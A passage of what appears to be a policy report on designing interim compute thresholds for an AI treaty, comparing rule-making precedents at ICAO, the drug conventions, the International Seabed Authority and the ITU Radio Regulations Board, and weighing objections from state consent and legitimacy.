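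Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the single market but not to the EU, so ESMA's 2020 decision did not bind their traders directly. The EFTA Surveillance Authority adopted a parallel measure for those three countries and, in cooperation with ESMA, let it expire on the same day as ESMA's.

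## Aviation standards: what ICAO's experts and its Council each decide

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, maintains more than 12,000 technical standards and recommended practices, on matters from pilots' licences to air traffic control. Its experts only recommend standards. A council of governments adopts them, and a state can usually opt out of a standard by notifying ICAO that its own rules differ.

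ICAO is still a useful precedent for an interim compute threshold because it updates technical rules without negotiating a new treaty each time. In 2016, its Council also adopted an interim ban on carrying lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, after one group of ICAO experts had voted against the ban and another had recommended it.

### From expert panel to standard

The procedure comes from the 1944 Chicago Convention, which created ICAO. Article 37 of the official text, the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), commits states to the highest practicable degree of uniformity and requires ICAO to adopt standards and amend them as necessary. ICAO's standards now fill 19 annexes to the Convention.

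A proposal normally starts in a panel of specialists from governments and industry. The panel sends it to the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body. States nominate the commissioners and the Council appoints them for three years, but according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* they act independently and do not represent their governments. The Convention originally provided for 12 commissioners. An amendment that took effect in June 2026 allows 21, and there were 19 that October.

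ICAO then asks all member states for comments, and the Commission reviews the replies. Under Article 57, the Commission can only recommend a standard. The Council decides whether to adopt it, and Article 90 requires a two-thirds majority. The Assembly of all member states elects the states that sit on the Council. It filled four new seats on 20 November 2026, which brought the Council from 36 members to 40, as allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026) reports. A two-thirds majority therefore now requires 27 votes.

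After the Council adopts a standard, member states have about three months to register disapproval, or longer if the Council allows it. Only a majority of all members, currently 97 states, can stop the standard. This is a form of tacit consent, because ICAO counts silence as a lack of disapproval, but a single objection cannot block the standard.

ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 54 to Annex 11* (2025) gives the dates for an uncontroversial change that clarified who is responsible for supplying weather information to air traffic services.

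| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2022 | The Commission reviews the panel's proposal |
| 26 January 2023 | ICAO asks states for comments |
| 13 June 2024 | The Commission completes its final review |
| 2 April 2025 | The Council adopts the amendment |
| 4 August 2025 | The period for disapproval ends and the amendment takes effect |
| 27 October 2025 | Deadline for states to report how their own rules will differ |
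| 27 November 2025 | States have to apply the amendment |

The process took three years, although ICAO expected the change to cost governments very little and industry nothing. Only 74 of the 193 states had replied to the consultation by the final review.

ICAO says a standard usually takes about two years to go from first proposal to adoption. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates, an AI treaty that copied this procedure would adopt thresholds that were already badly out of date.

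Amending the Convention itself takes far longer. States signed the amendments that enlarged the Council and the Commission in October 2016. Each needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO received the last one, from Ecuador, on 12 June 2026. If an AI treaty put the compute threshold in its main text and required states to ratify every change, changes could take similarly long. Putting the threshold in an annex that a council can amend by vote avoids that wait, even if the technical body has no power of its own.

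### Opting out

Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. The state must notify ICAO immediately, or within sixty days if the Council has just amended the standard. The state needs no approval, and the article does not limit how far it may depart from the standard. ICAO's letter about Amendment 54 therefore describes standards as having only "conditional binding force". When Panama signed the Convention, it declared that it understood the technical annexes to be recommendations and not obligations.

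A government that objected to Amendment 54 still had to file a separate notice if it did not intend to comply, because disapproving of a standard does not count as opting out of it.

States cannot opt out of the rules of the air over the high seas. Under Article 12, the rules made under the Convention apply there, because no state controls that airspace and two aircraft following different rules could collide. In principle, 27 members of the Council can therefore write a flight rule that binds all 193 states over the oceans, unless 97 of them object. Governments still hold this power, which is the strongest rule-making power in the ICAO system.

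ICAO asks states to say whether a national rule is stricter than the standard, less protective, or a different way to reach the same goal. An AI treaty could use that distinction to limit opt-outs, letting a state set a lower compute threshold than the common one but not a higher one.

### What ICAO's audits found

Many governments depart from standards without telling ICAO, so other states don't know what to expect. In 2013 the Council reported to the Assembly, in ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, that audits had found the reporting of differences from the standards "far from satisfactory". Most of the states that fell short had no effective procedure for identifying differences, and 52 per cent of the audited states had no formal training programme for the staff who did this work.

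The Council also blamed the number of amendments, which had been high for five years and left governments struggling to keep up. It proposed that ICAO amend each annex at most once a calendar year. An AI treaty would probably have to update its threshold more often, but it would have one number to change rather than thousands of provisions.

ICAO was also slow to publish the differences that states had reported. In some cases it published them an average of 22 months after an amendment applied, and as late as 45 months after. ICAO has since moved much of the reporting online, but in a note attached to its 2025 letter it still described the timeliness of notifications as "not entirely satisfactory".

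The audits measured how well states report differences, not how often they break the standards. The results suggest that many governments failed to report properly because they lacked staff and procedures. That would be less of a problem under a compute treaty, because the few countries that can host very large training runs have capable administrations. But those countries would also have much stronger reasons to hide a run than most governments have to hide a minor difference in their aviation rules. Self-reporting would therefore probably be least reliable for the most important runs.

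### The interim ban on battery cargo

When one of the lithium-ion batteries used in phones and laptops overheats, it can set off the batteries around it, a process called thermal runaway. In 2015, associations of aircraft manufacturers and airline pilots warned that a dense shipment could produce a fire too large for the protection systems in an aircraft's hold. They wanted ICAO to keep such shipments off passenger aircraft until there was a safer way to carry them.

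ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel rejected a ban that October by 11 votes to 7, according to Claims Journal's *UN Panel Rejects Rechargable Battery Ban on Air Shipments Despite Fire Risk* (2015). The United States, Russia, Brazil, China and Spain voted for the ban, as did the pilots and the manufacturers.

*Battery Ban Recommended* (Jackman, 2016) describes the panel's debate. The majority preferred to limit the number of batteries in a shipment and require that they be no more than 30 per cent charged. They thought this would reduce the risk to an acceptable level without damaging trade as a ban would. They also feared that a ban would lead some shippers to send batteries without declaring them, which could be more dangerous. Supporters of the ban replied that without a tested packaging standard, only a ban would make the flights safe enough.

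The panel favoured a lower charge limit than the 55 per cent the battery industry had asked for. The industry wanted the higher limit because cells can deteriorate if they spend a long time at a low charge. Researchers from the US Federal Aviation Administration had found that at 30 per cent, thermal runaway did not spread in most of the cells they tested. This supported the lower limit, but the exceptions left doubt about whether it was enough.

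In a statement from ICAO (2015) on 4 November, the Council's president, Olumuyiwa Benard Aliu, said the panel's charge limit "was felt to be prudent enough to improve aviation safety". The Air Navigation Commission disagreed, and on 27 January 2016 it recommended a ban. The Council adopted one on 22 February, with effect from 1 April (National Law Review, *International Civil Aviation Organization Bans Bulk Shipments of Lithium Batteries as Cargo*, 2016). The ban did not cover batteries inside passengers' devices or shipments on cargo aircraft.

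A trade association for the battery industry called the Commission's recommendation an "unprecedented departure from ICAO's procedures" because it overrode the panel. The decision was unusual, but the Convention does not require the Commission to follow a panel, or the Council to follow either of them.

The Council acted on the Commission's advice in 26 days, and the ban applied 39 days later. It could move this fast because the packing rules are in ICAO's Technical Instructions, a detailed manual that the Council can change without the disapproval period that applies to annexes. An AI treaty's drafters could put the compute threshold in a similar document, ranked below the annexes.

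This speed weakens the case for letting a technical body issue interim values. ICAO's Council is permanent, so it did not have to wait for an annual conference, and no single state could veto the ban. An AI treaty with a similar council might set a new threshold within a month, even if its experts could only give advice. The two-member council in MIRI's November draft could meet just as quickly, but it could not act if the United States and China disagreed.

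The case also shows that it matters which experts hold the power to issue interim rules. The Dangerous Goods Panel would not have used that power to impose the ban, whereas the Air Navigation Commission would have, perhaps a few weeks before the ban was actually issued. The panel knew more about batteries, while the Commission was responsible for air safety as a whole. A compute treaty could face the same split between specialists in training efficiency and a committee that looks at AI risk more broadly, so its text would need to name the body that decides.

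ICAO gave the ban no expiry date. ICAO (2016) announced that the ban would stay in force while work continued on a packaging standard, which it expected by 2018. The ban was still in force in 2025 and appears to remain so. It is an example of a persistence rule, and it shows that an interim measure can last several times longer than planned.

Linking the ban to a packaging standard gave battery companies a reason to help develop one, because they could not ship on passenger aircraft until it existed, but this was evidently not enough to end the ban on schedule. An AI treaty could keep a lower threshold in force until the states agreed on a safety test for larger models. States that wanted larger runs would then have a reason to finish the test, but those that preferred the low threshold could benefit from delaying it. Setting a fixed date for the council to vote on the threshold, whether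 or not the test was ready, would reduce the incentive to delay.

The panel had worried about undeclared shipments, and the problems ICAO listed for its experts to address included the risk that a ban could increase non-compliance. A sudden cut to a compute threshold might likewise lead some developers to hide their runs.

### Why an opt-out would weaken a compute cap

Aviation can tolerate opt-outs because other states can protect themselves. Under Article 33, a state has to recognise a foreign aircraft's safety certificate only if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that fell short of a standard must have its shortcomings listed on its certificate, and it can fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. A government that relaxes its rules may save its airlines some money but puts their foreign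 routes at risk.

Article 35 also lets each state ban dangerous cargo in its own territory, provided it treats domestic and foreign aircraft alike. If the Council had rejected the battery ban, the United States could still have kept those shipments off passenger flights to and from its airports.

These protections would not work nearly as well for AI. A government can forbid large training runs at home, but that does not protect it from a dangerous model trained abroad. A country that exceeds the limit may also gain a commercial or military advantage, whereas an airline gains little from an aircraft that other countries turn away.

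In the three-state example from bargaining theory, the technical body cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.3 FLOP, while state C, which has the largest AI industry, wanted 10^26.2. With an opt-out like the one in Article 38, C could notify the others that it would use 10^26.2. Its developers could then train with about eight times as much compute as developers in A and B. This is better for C than a veto, which would only have restored 10^26 for everyone. A and B might then opt out too, for fear of falling behind, even though both wanted a lower threshold.

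States could try to recreate aviation's penalties by refusing to sell AI chips to a country that opted out, or by closing their markets to its models. This might deter a country that depends on imported chips, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. A developer can also use a new model for research at home without another state's permission, which an airline needs to fly an international route.

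An opt-out would do little harm in the more routine parts of an AI treaty. If one state required its developers to report compute in a different format, the others could convert the figures. The high-seas rule is a better model for the cap, because a single state's departure from either would endanger everyone else. But governments accepted that rule for airspace that none of them controls. Training runs take place on national territory, so the precedent is only modest evidence that governments would accept a binding cap on them.

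Some of the Convention's other exceptions would also be dangerous to copy. The Convention does not apply to military aircraft, and an AI treaty with the same exemption would let a government move a forbidden training run to its defence ministry. Article 89 restores a state's freedom of action in wartime, or when it declares a national emergency and notifies the Council. A government that feared it was losing an AI race could declare an emergency just when the cap was most needed.

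Article 41 of the Convention also exempts an aircraft type from a new airworthiness standard if the manufacturer submits the prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. This exemption is reasonable for aircraft, which take many years to develop, but three years would be far too long for AI training.

If a treaty had no opt-out, a state that strongly opposed an interim value might withdraw. The Chicago Convention requires a year's notice for withdrawal. A similar clause in an AI treaty would keep the state legally bound until a thirty-day or six-month interim value expired, and give the other members time to negotiate before the state left.

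## Drug control, seabed mining and radio: rules that bind provisionally

The treaties on drugs, seabed mining and radio frequencies all let a rule bind states before the body with final authority has considered it. Governments issue the provisional rule in drug control and seabed mining, while a board of twelve independent experts issues it in radio. In 2020 the board set a number that was to apply until an agreed method replaced it. The board is therefore the closest treaty precedent for an interim compute threshold, although its number only determined when a country had to seek its neighbours' agreement.

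The three bodies have also used their powers very differently. The drugs commission appears not to have used its power in fifty years, and the seabed council's provisional rules each lasted about a day. The radio board has issued or changed rules about twice a year since 1994.

### Provisional control of new drugs

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, adopted in 1961, restricts drugs such as heroin and morphine to medical and scientific use. Before a new drug is added, the World Health Organization (WHO) normally assesses how dangerous and how medically useful it is, and the UN's 53-state Commission on Narcotic Drugs then votes on WHO's recommendation.

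Article 3(3) lets the Commission act before WHO has finished assessing a substance. In the treaty text published by the United Nations (1961), the Commission may decide that "the Parties apply provisionally to that substance all measures of control" that cover the drugs in Schedule I, the convention's main list. A state or WHO must first formally propose the substance. The decision needs only a simple majority of the Commission, and it binds every state in the convention, including those without a seat on the Commission. The controls have no end date and last until the Commission takes its ordinary decision, which makes this a persistence rule.

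The Commission seems to have used this power rarely, if ever. According to *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014), nobody had invoked provisional controls under the current drug treaties until 2014. That year the United Kingdom did so for mephedrone, a stimulant, citing its widespread use and the success of the British ban. But the United Kingdom relied on the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which only asks other states to consider provisional controls. The binding version in the Single Convention had been available for almost fifty years by then.

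Provisional control does not seem to have become routine since then. At a Commission meeting in 2024, a speaker apparently from the United States still called it an option worth exploring and noted that the treaties give few details on how to apply it, according to informal notes in CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024).

Timing probably explains much of the reluctance. The Commission normally votes on new substances each spring, and WHO's experts tend to meet the autumn before. In October 2025 they reviewed three new synthetic drugs, and by January WHO had recommended controls on all three (UNODC, *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling*, 2026). The Commission had approved the controls by 23 April (WHO, 2026). An ordinary decision under the 1961 convention also binds each state as soon as it receives notice (see the chart in UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures*). A provisional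 order would therefore save time mainly when a dangerous drug appeared too late for WHO to review it but in time for the Commission's session.

Governments can also act faster at home. In a document from the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2017), they committed to consider interim national steps, such as provisional controls, while a substance is under review. Indonesia's speaker at the 2024 meeting said the country's health ministry could often add a substance to its list within a month. An AI treaty would need an international power more than the drug treaties do, because a national compute limit does little against models trained abroad.

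Hallam and colleagues object that provisional control bypasses WHO's scientific review. A mistake could harm patients. Ketamine, for example, is often the only anaesthetic available in poor countries. WHO's experts advised against international control of it in 2006 and again in 2012, while the Commission kept urging governments to restrict it nationally. If the Commission put such a drug under provisional control, patients could go without surgery before the experts had given their opinion.

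Such an error could also last for years. WHO's drug committee is supposed to meet at least every two years, but a shortage of money once forced it to postpone its regular meetings for six years. A substance placed under provisional control at the start of that gap could have stayed there for all six years without any experts finding that it should be controlled. An AI treaty with a persistence rule would need to fund reviews of interim values reliably or set a deadline for them.

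Even a binding order works only as fast as governments carry it out. The Commission already had a provisional power under a 1948 protocol, but in *Provisional control of new narcotic drugs* (1959), the UN Economic and Social Council complained that some countries had taken a considerable time to control drugs after WHO had found them addictive. It urged governments to consider provisional controls as soon as another state raised concerns about a drug, without waiting even for the Commission.

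### A temporary American ban that lasted seven years

Under the US Controlled Substances Act, the government can temporarily place a drug in the strictest category if this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The order lasts two years, and the government can extend it by up to one year. It does not have to wait for the full scientific and medical evaluation that permanent control normally requires.

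In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used this power to control a whole class of drugs, the fentanyl-related substances. Fentanyl is a powerful opioid, and illegal manufacturers had been making small changes to its molecule to get around bans on individual drugs. The order covered any substance with certain changes to fentanyl's structure, including substances nobody had made yet.

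Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law* objects that some fentanyl-related substances are weaker than fentanyl, that researchers have not studied them thoroughly, and that prosecutors do not have to show that a particular one has any effect on the brain. A compute threshold also covers future models on the basis of one measurable feature, and it is open to similar criticism.

The order was due to expire on 6 February 2020. That day, Congress extended it until May 2021, and it later granted several more extensions while it considered bills to make the ban permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*. The last extension would have run out in September 2025 (American Association of Oral and Maxillofacial Surgeons, *Bill to combat illicit fentanyl signed into law*). The permanent ban, U.S. Congress'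 *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), became law on 16 July 2025. By then the temporary ban had lasted almost seven and a half years, although the DEA could have maintained it for at most three on its own authority.

Congress may have kept extending the order because letting it lapse would have made it harder to prosecute people for selling some potentially lethal opioids. This resembles the case in the three-state model where every state wants to move the old threshold. Congress had to vote each time the order was about to expire, but it could extend the order without deciding whether the DEA had defined the class too broadly.

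Governments could also keep extending an interim compute threshold if they came to see its expiry as dangerous. The treaty could require the technical body to test some of the models between the old and new thresholds during each extension and publish the results. If most of the tested models proved harmless, governments would at least have that evidence before they voted again.

### Seabed rules that wait for the Assembly

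The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. All its member states sit in its Assembly, and 36 of them sit on its Council. Article 162(2)(o)(ii) of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention requires the Council to "adopt and apply provisionally, pending approval by the Assembly" the Authority's rules on exploration and mining. The rules remain in effect until the Assembly approves them or the Council amends them in light of the Assembly's views. The Assembly therefore cannot end a rule simply by withholding approval.

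The Council has used this power at least three times. It provisionally applied rules on exploring for polymetallic nodules, which are metal-rich lumps on the seabed, from 13 July 2000 (International Seabed Authority, 2000). It did the same for metal sulphide deposits (International Seabed Authority, 2010) and, on 26 July 2012, for cobalt-rich crusts (International Seabed Authority, *Decision of the Council relating to the Regulations on Prospecting and Exploration*, 2012). The Assembly approved each set of rules the same day or shortly afterwards, so their provisional status made almost no practical difference.

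The long delays came before the Council acted. Russia asked for rules on sulphides and crusts in 1998. The Convention allows three years from such a request, but the Council took twelve years to adopt the rules on sulphides and fourteen for those on crusts. It can adopt rules only by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. The Council can apply rules provisionally without waiting for the Assembly, but any one of its 36 member states can still block them.

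Rules for commercial mining have been harder to agree on than rules for exploration. A 1994 agreement that revised the Convention's mining provisions contains a "two-year rule", under which a state can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. The Pacific state of Nauru did so in 2021, but the rules were still unfinished when the deadline passed in July 2023. If someone has applied to mine by the deadline, the Council must still "consider and provisionally approve" the plan (quoted in International Seabed Authority, *Co-Facilitators Briefing Note*, 2023). Governments have disagreed about whether this obliges the Council to approve an application or only to consider it.

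The two-year rule puts pressure on states that want strict rules, because mining might begin if they keep negotiating. The equivalent in an AI treaty would let a large training run go ahead because governments had failed to agree on a threshold. A provisional clause can thus favour either caution or development, and the drafters would have to decide which.

### The seabed experts

The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission drafts the rules and advises the Council, but it cannot put a rule into force, even temporarily. States nominate the Commission's members and the Council elects them. In a submission to the Authority, the Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) pointed to provisions that require the Commission to follow the Council's guidelines.

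The Commission has more power over individual projects. Under the 1994 agreement, when it recommends approving a plan of work, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of its chambers, which group states with similar interests. If the Council does not decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved. An AI treaty could treat a proposed threshold the same way, letting it take effect unless the treaty's council voted it down within a set period.

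Environmental groups and some governments have criticised the Commission for holding most of its meetings in private. Critics also object that some members have ties to companies or state agencies with an interest in exploration contracts. The Convention bars members from having a financial interest in seabed mining, but a salary from a government that sponsors a mining company may not count as one.

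Some meetings can reasonably be closed, because companies give the Commission commercially valuable data and its rules of procedure (International Seabed Authority, 2023) forbid members to disclose industrial secrets even after they leave. But this does not justify closing discussions of general rules, which need not reveal any company's data. A technical body setting a compute threshold could likewise examine a developer's training records in private and debate the threshold in public.

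The Council can also issue emergency orders to suspend or change mining operations that threaten serious harm to the marine environment. When it adopted the nodule rules in 2000, it had not decided what would happen if a company could not or would not obey such an order. It asked the secretariat to study possible guarantees and planned to return to the question before companies began testing mining equipment. Postponing the question was fairly safe because those tests were years away. A treaty that lets its technical body pause training runs would have to settle enforcement first, since a developer could finish a run in a few months.

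### Radio rules made by twelve experts

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, maintains the Radio Regulations, the treaty that governs the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Governments revise it at a world radiocommunication conference every three or four years. Between conferences, ITU staff apply the treaty to thousands of satellites and radio stations, and sometimes find that it contradicts itself or does not cover a problem.

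The Radio Regulations Board fills such gaps with Rules of Procedure. ITU's member states elect the board's twelve part-time members at a separate conference, according to ITU's *Radio Regulations Board (RRB)*. Under Article 14 of ITU's constitution, members serve as "custodians of an international public trust" and do not represent their countries. They may not take instructions from any government or company, and must stay out of decisions that directly concern their own country. The same article allows their rules to include technical criteria. Any "continuing disagreement" about a rule goes to the next world conference.

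The 2008 version of ITU's *Internal arrangements and working methods of the Radio Regulations Board* sets out the detailed procedure. ITU's staff draft a rule and send it to all member states at least ten weeks before the Board meets. Any comments from states are due at least four weeks before the meeting. The Board tries to decide unanimously, but eight of the twelve members can approve a rule, which normally takes effect at once. The rule has no expiry date, and a state cannot suspend it by objecting.

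The Board may make a rule only when there is a clear need, and the rule must not relax the Radio Regulations. When a rule deals with a flaw in the Regulations, the Board must also suggest a correction to the next conference, where governments can add it to the treaty. After the 2019 conference, for example, the Board deleted several rules because new treaty provisions had replaced them.

The Board uses its power regularly. ITU's *Approved New Rules of Procedure CR Circular Letters* lists 65 circulars from December 1994 to December 2025. The Board approved further changes at a meeting that ended on 3 July 2026, according to ITU's *Rules of Procedure approved by the Radio Regulations Board* (2026). Between the 2019 and 2023 conferences, it added 17 rules, modified 27 and deleted 5, according to the totals in ITU's *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023).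 Most of this work implemented the 2019 conference's decisions.

One of those changes set an interim threshold. The 2019 conference had dealt with mobile broadband stations in the 45.5 to 47 gigahertz band. These stations may need the agreement of other countries they could affect, but there was no agreed technical standard for identifying those countries. In October 2020 the Board approved a distance of 65 kilometres, with effect from 1 January 2021. A neighbouring country counted as potentially affected if a planned station was within that distance of its border. The figure was to apply until the Radio Regulations or an ITU recommendation contained an agreed method.

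The Board could choose 65 kilometres because the governments had left the number blank, but it could not have replaced a distance already in the treaty. If an AI treaty fixed its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a board with the same powers could clarify how to count the operations but could not change the figure. The drafters could instead define the threshold's purpose, leave the figure open, and let the technical body set it until the party conference agreed on one. To act again once the agreed figure was out of date, the body would need a broader power than ITU's members have given their Board.

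### A disputed radio rule, from draft to conference

Most of the Board's rules are technical and attract little opposition. A dispute over Intersputnik, a satellite organisation with 26 member states, tested what happens when a government objects strongly. *World Radiocommunication Conference 2012* (Morozova, 2012) describes the dispute in detail, but Morozova was the head of Intersputnik's legal service and was writing for one side.

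States that share a satellite network need one government to deal with ITU on their behalf. In 2010 Intersputnik decided to replace the government that did this for three of its networks, but that government refused to step down. ITU's practice was to make the change only if both the old and the new government confirmed it, so one member could block a decision by the whole organisation.

The Board had faced the same problem in 2006, when Venezuela did not respond to a request from four other South American countries to replace it. Venezuela eventually agreed, so the Board dropped the idea of a general rule. In spring 2011 it concluded that no existing provision covered the Intersputnik dispute, and asked ITU's staff to draft one.

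| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 April 2011 | ITU sends all member states a draft that removes the old government's veto |
| 13 to 21 June 2011 | The Board approves the draft unchanged, and it takes effect immediately |
| 26 July 2011 | ITU publishes the change of government for the three networks |
| 31 October to 4 November 2011 | The old government asks the Board to reconsider, and the Board refuses |
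| 23 January to 17 February 2012 | The world conference reviews the rule and leaves it as it is |

During the consultation, six governments, five of them members of Intersputnik, supported the draft. The old government proposed a version that would have kept its veto, and two other governments backed that version. The Board rejected it because it would have solved nothing.

The rule took effect less than three months after the Board asked for a draft, and governments reviewed it about eight months later. By Epoch AI's central estimate, frontier training compute grows by roughly a third during a ten-week consultation, so a technical body could follow this procedure without falling far behind. The old government lost its role months before the conference heard its objection. The conference could have reversed that change by having ITU correct its records, but an increase in a compute threshold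 would be much harder to undo.

The Board is independent but cautious. A column in Via Satellite (2011) reports that it rarely challenges a government's factual claims, even when they are "obviously a stretch", and that it asks governments to settle their differences over several meetings before it will decide. This caution may have helped the Board keep governments' trust, but it would be a serious weakness in a body that had to decide whether a government was understating the compute its developers used.

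### Who issues the binding rule

| Power | Issuer | Trigger | Duration | Who confirms | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug control, Article 3(3) of the Single Convention | The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 states | A formal proposal to control a new substance | Until the Commission takes its ordinary decision | The Commission, after WHO's assessment | Apparently none by 2014, and no sign of regular use since |
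| US temporary drug control | The DEA, a law enforcement agency | An imminent hazard to public safety | Two years, with one more possible | Congress, in the fentanyl case | The 2018 fentanyl order lasted until July 2025 through repeated extensions |
| Seabed rules, Article 162(2)(o)(ii) | The Council, made up of 36 states, by consensus | The Council's adoption of new rules | Until the Assembly approves the rules or the Council amends them | The Assembly | At least three sets of exploration rules, in 2000, 2010 and 2012 |
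| Radio Rules of Procedure | The Radio Regulations Board, made up of twelve independent experts | A gap, an inconsistency or a practice that needs a written rule | No end date | The next world conference, if a dispute continues | About two circulars a year since 1994 |

Independent experts issue the binding rule in only one of these four cases, the radio board. The DEA is a national agency, and in the other two cases states decide after receiving expert advice or while waiting for it. ICAO's Council also consists of states, while ESMA, run by national regulators, falls between states and independent experts. These few examples cannot show how common such powers are across all treaties, but the radio board is an exception to Guzman and Landsidle's claim that states almost never let others make binding rules for them. The exception is narrow because the board mostly works out the details of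 what governments have already decided.

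## Legitimacy: the objection from state consent, and what surveys find

If an interim value forces a country's developers to stop a training run, their government could object that it never agreed to that number. Governments could make the same objection to the radio board's rules, but those rules rarely do them much harm. A compute threshold can determine whether a country's most valuable companies may train their next models.

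The objection has four steps. A treaty binds a state because the state consented to it. An interim value imposes a duty that no state has approved, so a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that was lawful on Monday may be illegal on Tuesday. That duty affects national security and a major industry, so it is too important for consent to be inferred from a state's general decision to join the treaty. The value therefore has no authority over the state, regardless of the treaty's text.

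The objection from state consent is legally weak. Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, describes a form of legitimacy that depends only on legality, in which an order has authority if the body that issued it followed the rules for making such orders. He adds that nothing in international law prevents states from agreeing to let a majority bind them.

A rule may be legal and still have a poor claim to obedience. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule. Whether an institution has this right is a moral question, but surveys can help show whether people believe it does.

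### Consent given in advance

The main reply is that states consent to the procedure when they join. Bodansky distinguishes general consent to a system for making rules from specific consent to a particular rule. For example, a state can accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over future disputes, or only over one dispute it already knows about. Wiersema (2009), in *The New International Law-Makers*, points out that adjustments made by majority vote under the Montreal Protocol bind even the states that voted against them.

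This reply works well for a small, short-lived change. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and lets the technical body cut that figure by up to a factor of three for thirty days, without reissuing the cut. At worst, a country's developers would have to postpone runs between 3.3 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP by a month. Its government can work this out before ratifying and ask the developers what the delay would cost. A government that accepts this clause has come close to accepting every value the clause allows.

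The reply is much weaker if the body can reissue its values and measure each cut from the previous value. Cutting the threshold by a factor of three every month would bring it down to about 2 × 10^18 FLOP after a year, which a single H100 can perform in about half an hour. A government that ratified a treaty against dangerous AI would not have expected it to ban runs that small, so its ratification would show that it trusted the technical body, but hardly that it consented to that threshold.

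A treaty's purpose can also drift. Many governments joined the Ramsar Convention, a 1971 treaty on wetlands, mainly to protect waterfowl. According to Wiersema, its party conference has since changed the criteria for listing a wetland several times, and the criteria now cover fish and a wetland's relationship to major river basins. This was fairly harmless because each state still chooses which of its own wetlands to list. If a technical body began to use a compute threshold to limit AI's electricity use, it would also be relying on consent that states gave for something else, and the harm could be far greater.

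Wiersema quotes Jutta Brunnée, another legal scholar, who calls party conferences and their subsidiary bodies the main venues for lawmaking under environmental treaties. Wiersema argues that conference decisions usually "thicken" duties that states have already accepted, and that lawyers should ask how each decision relates to the original duty. On this approach, lowering a threshold so that it still marks the capability named in the treaty is easy to defend, but extending the ban from training models to using them is not. However, Wiersema is writing about conferences in which every member state has a vote, and states have no vote in a technical body. The argument therefore supports an interim value less strongly than a conference decision.

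Defenders of the technical body could appeal to its expertise instead of state consent, but expertise justifies only letting the body measure a risk, not letting it decide how much risk is acceptable. In an example Bodansky quotes from another lawyer, David Wirth, scientists can estimate what exposure to a chemical would give one person in a million cancer, but choosing one in a million over one in a thousand is a matter of public policy. Similarly, tests can show how much a model helps someone trying to build a weapon, but not how much help is too much. If the treaty answered that question, the states would have consented to the most political part of the decision.

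Consent also becomes less convincing with age, because technology and governments change. Buchanan and Keohane mention that states could periodically reaffirm the treaties that create international institutions. The power to issue interim values could expire every five years unless the states renewed it. The European Commission's five-year power over the 10^25 threshold, by contrast, renews automatically if nobody objects. Requiring a vote to renew would give better evidence of consent, but under a consensus rule one state could then end the power.

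### Can a legislature accept a number it has not seen?

The objection has a domestic version, which concerns the legislature's consent. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. Traditionally, amendments also bound only the states that ratified them. Bodansky explains that under many treaties, changes to technical annexes now bind a state unless it opts out, and that the executive usually makes that choice. New standards can therefore take effect without the legislature's explicit consent. An interim value goes further because even the executive cannot opt out.

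The parties to the Montreal Protocol made decisions about exemptions for methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that an Environmental Protection Agency rule allowed more of the chemical than those decisions permitted. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the decisions were political commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. Treating the decisions as enforceable law, it reasoned, would raise serious doubt about whether Congress could constitutionally delegate such lawmaking to an international body.

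The ruling does not settle what would happen to an interim compute threshold, because a treaty could make interim values expressly binding. Congress has also accepted future numbers before, by defining the Montreal Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include later adjustments by the parties. But the fastest way to carry out an interim value would be a national law that refers to whatever threshold is in force under the treaty, and the ruling suggests that such a law would be open to challenge in the United States.

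A safer law would set a highest and lowest threshold and require an American agency to adopt each interim value that falls within that range. The agency might be able to act quickly, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts foreign affairs from its usual requirement to consult the public on new rules. But the agency could also refuse or delay, which would put the United States in breach of the treaty even though its developers were obeying American law.

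### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent is not enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments violate their own citizens' rights, so their consent cannot give an institution moral authority. The consent of democracies counts for more, but even at home voters have little influence over most of what officials do. For an interim value, the chain of delegation would be longer still, running from voters through a parliament, a government and a treaty council to a Director-General.

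Their alternative combines the continuing consent of democratic states with tests of how an institution behaves and how open it is to outside criticism. They do not require a global democracy, which they consider unfeasible, or a perfectly just institution. The requirements are partly a matter of degree, and an institution that provides vital protection may be legitimate despite some failings if the alternatives are worse.

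The institution must not persistently violate basic human rights. A compute threshold could probably meet this condition, although the searches needed to enforce it might raise problems. The institution must also provide a benefit that people could not get otherwise, and its legitimacy is in question if a feasible alternative would do much better.

This second condition is harder for an interim value to meet, because a standing council may act almost as fast as the technical body, as ICAO's did with the battery ban. The technical body's power would be more useful when a council needs consensus and cannot reach it, but that is also when a state has most reason to complain that it did not consent.

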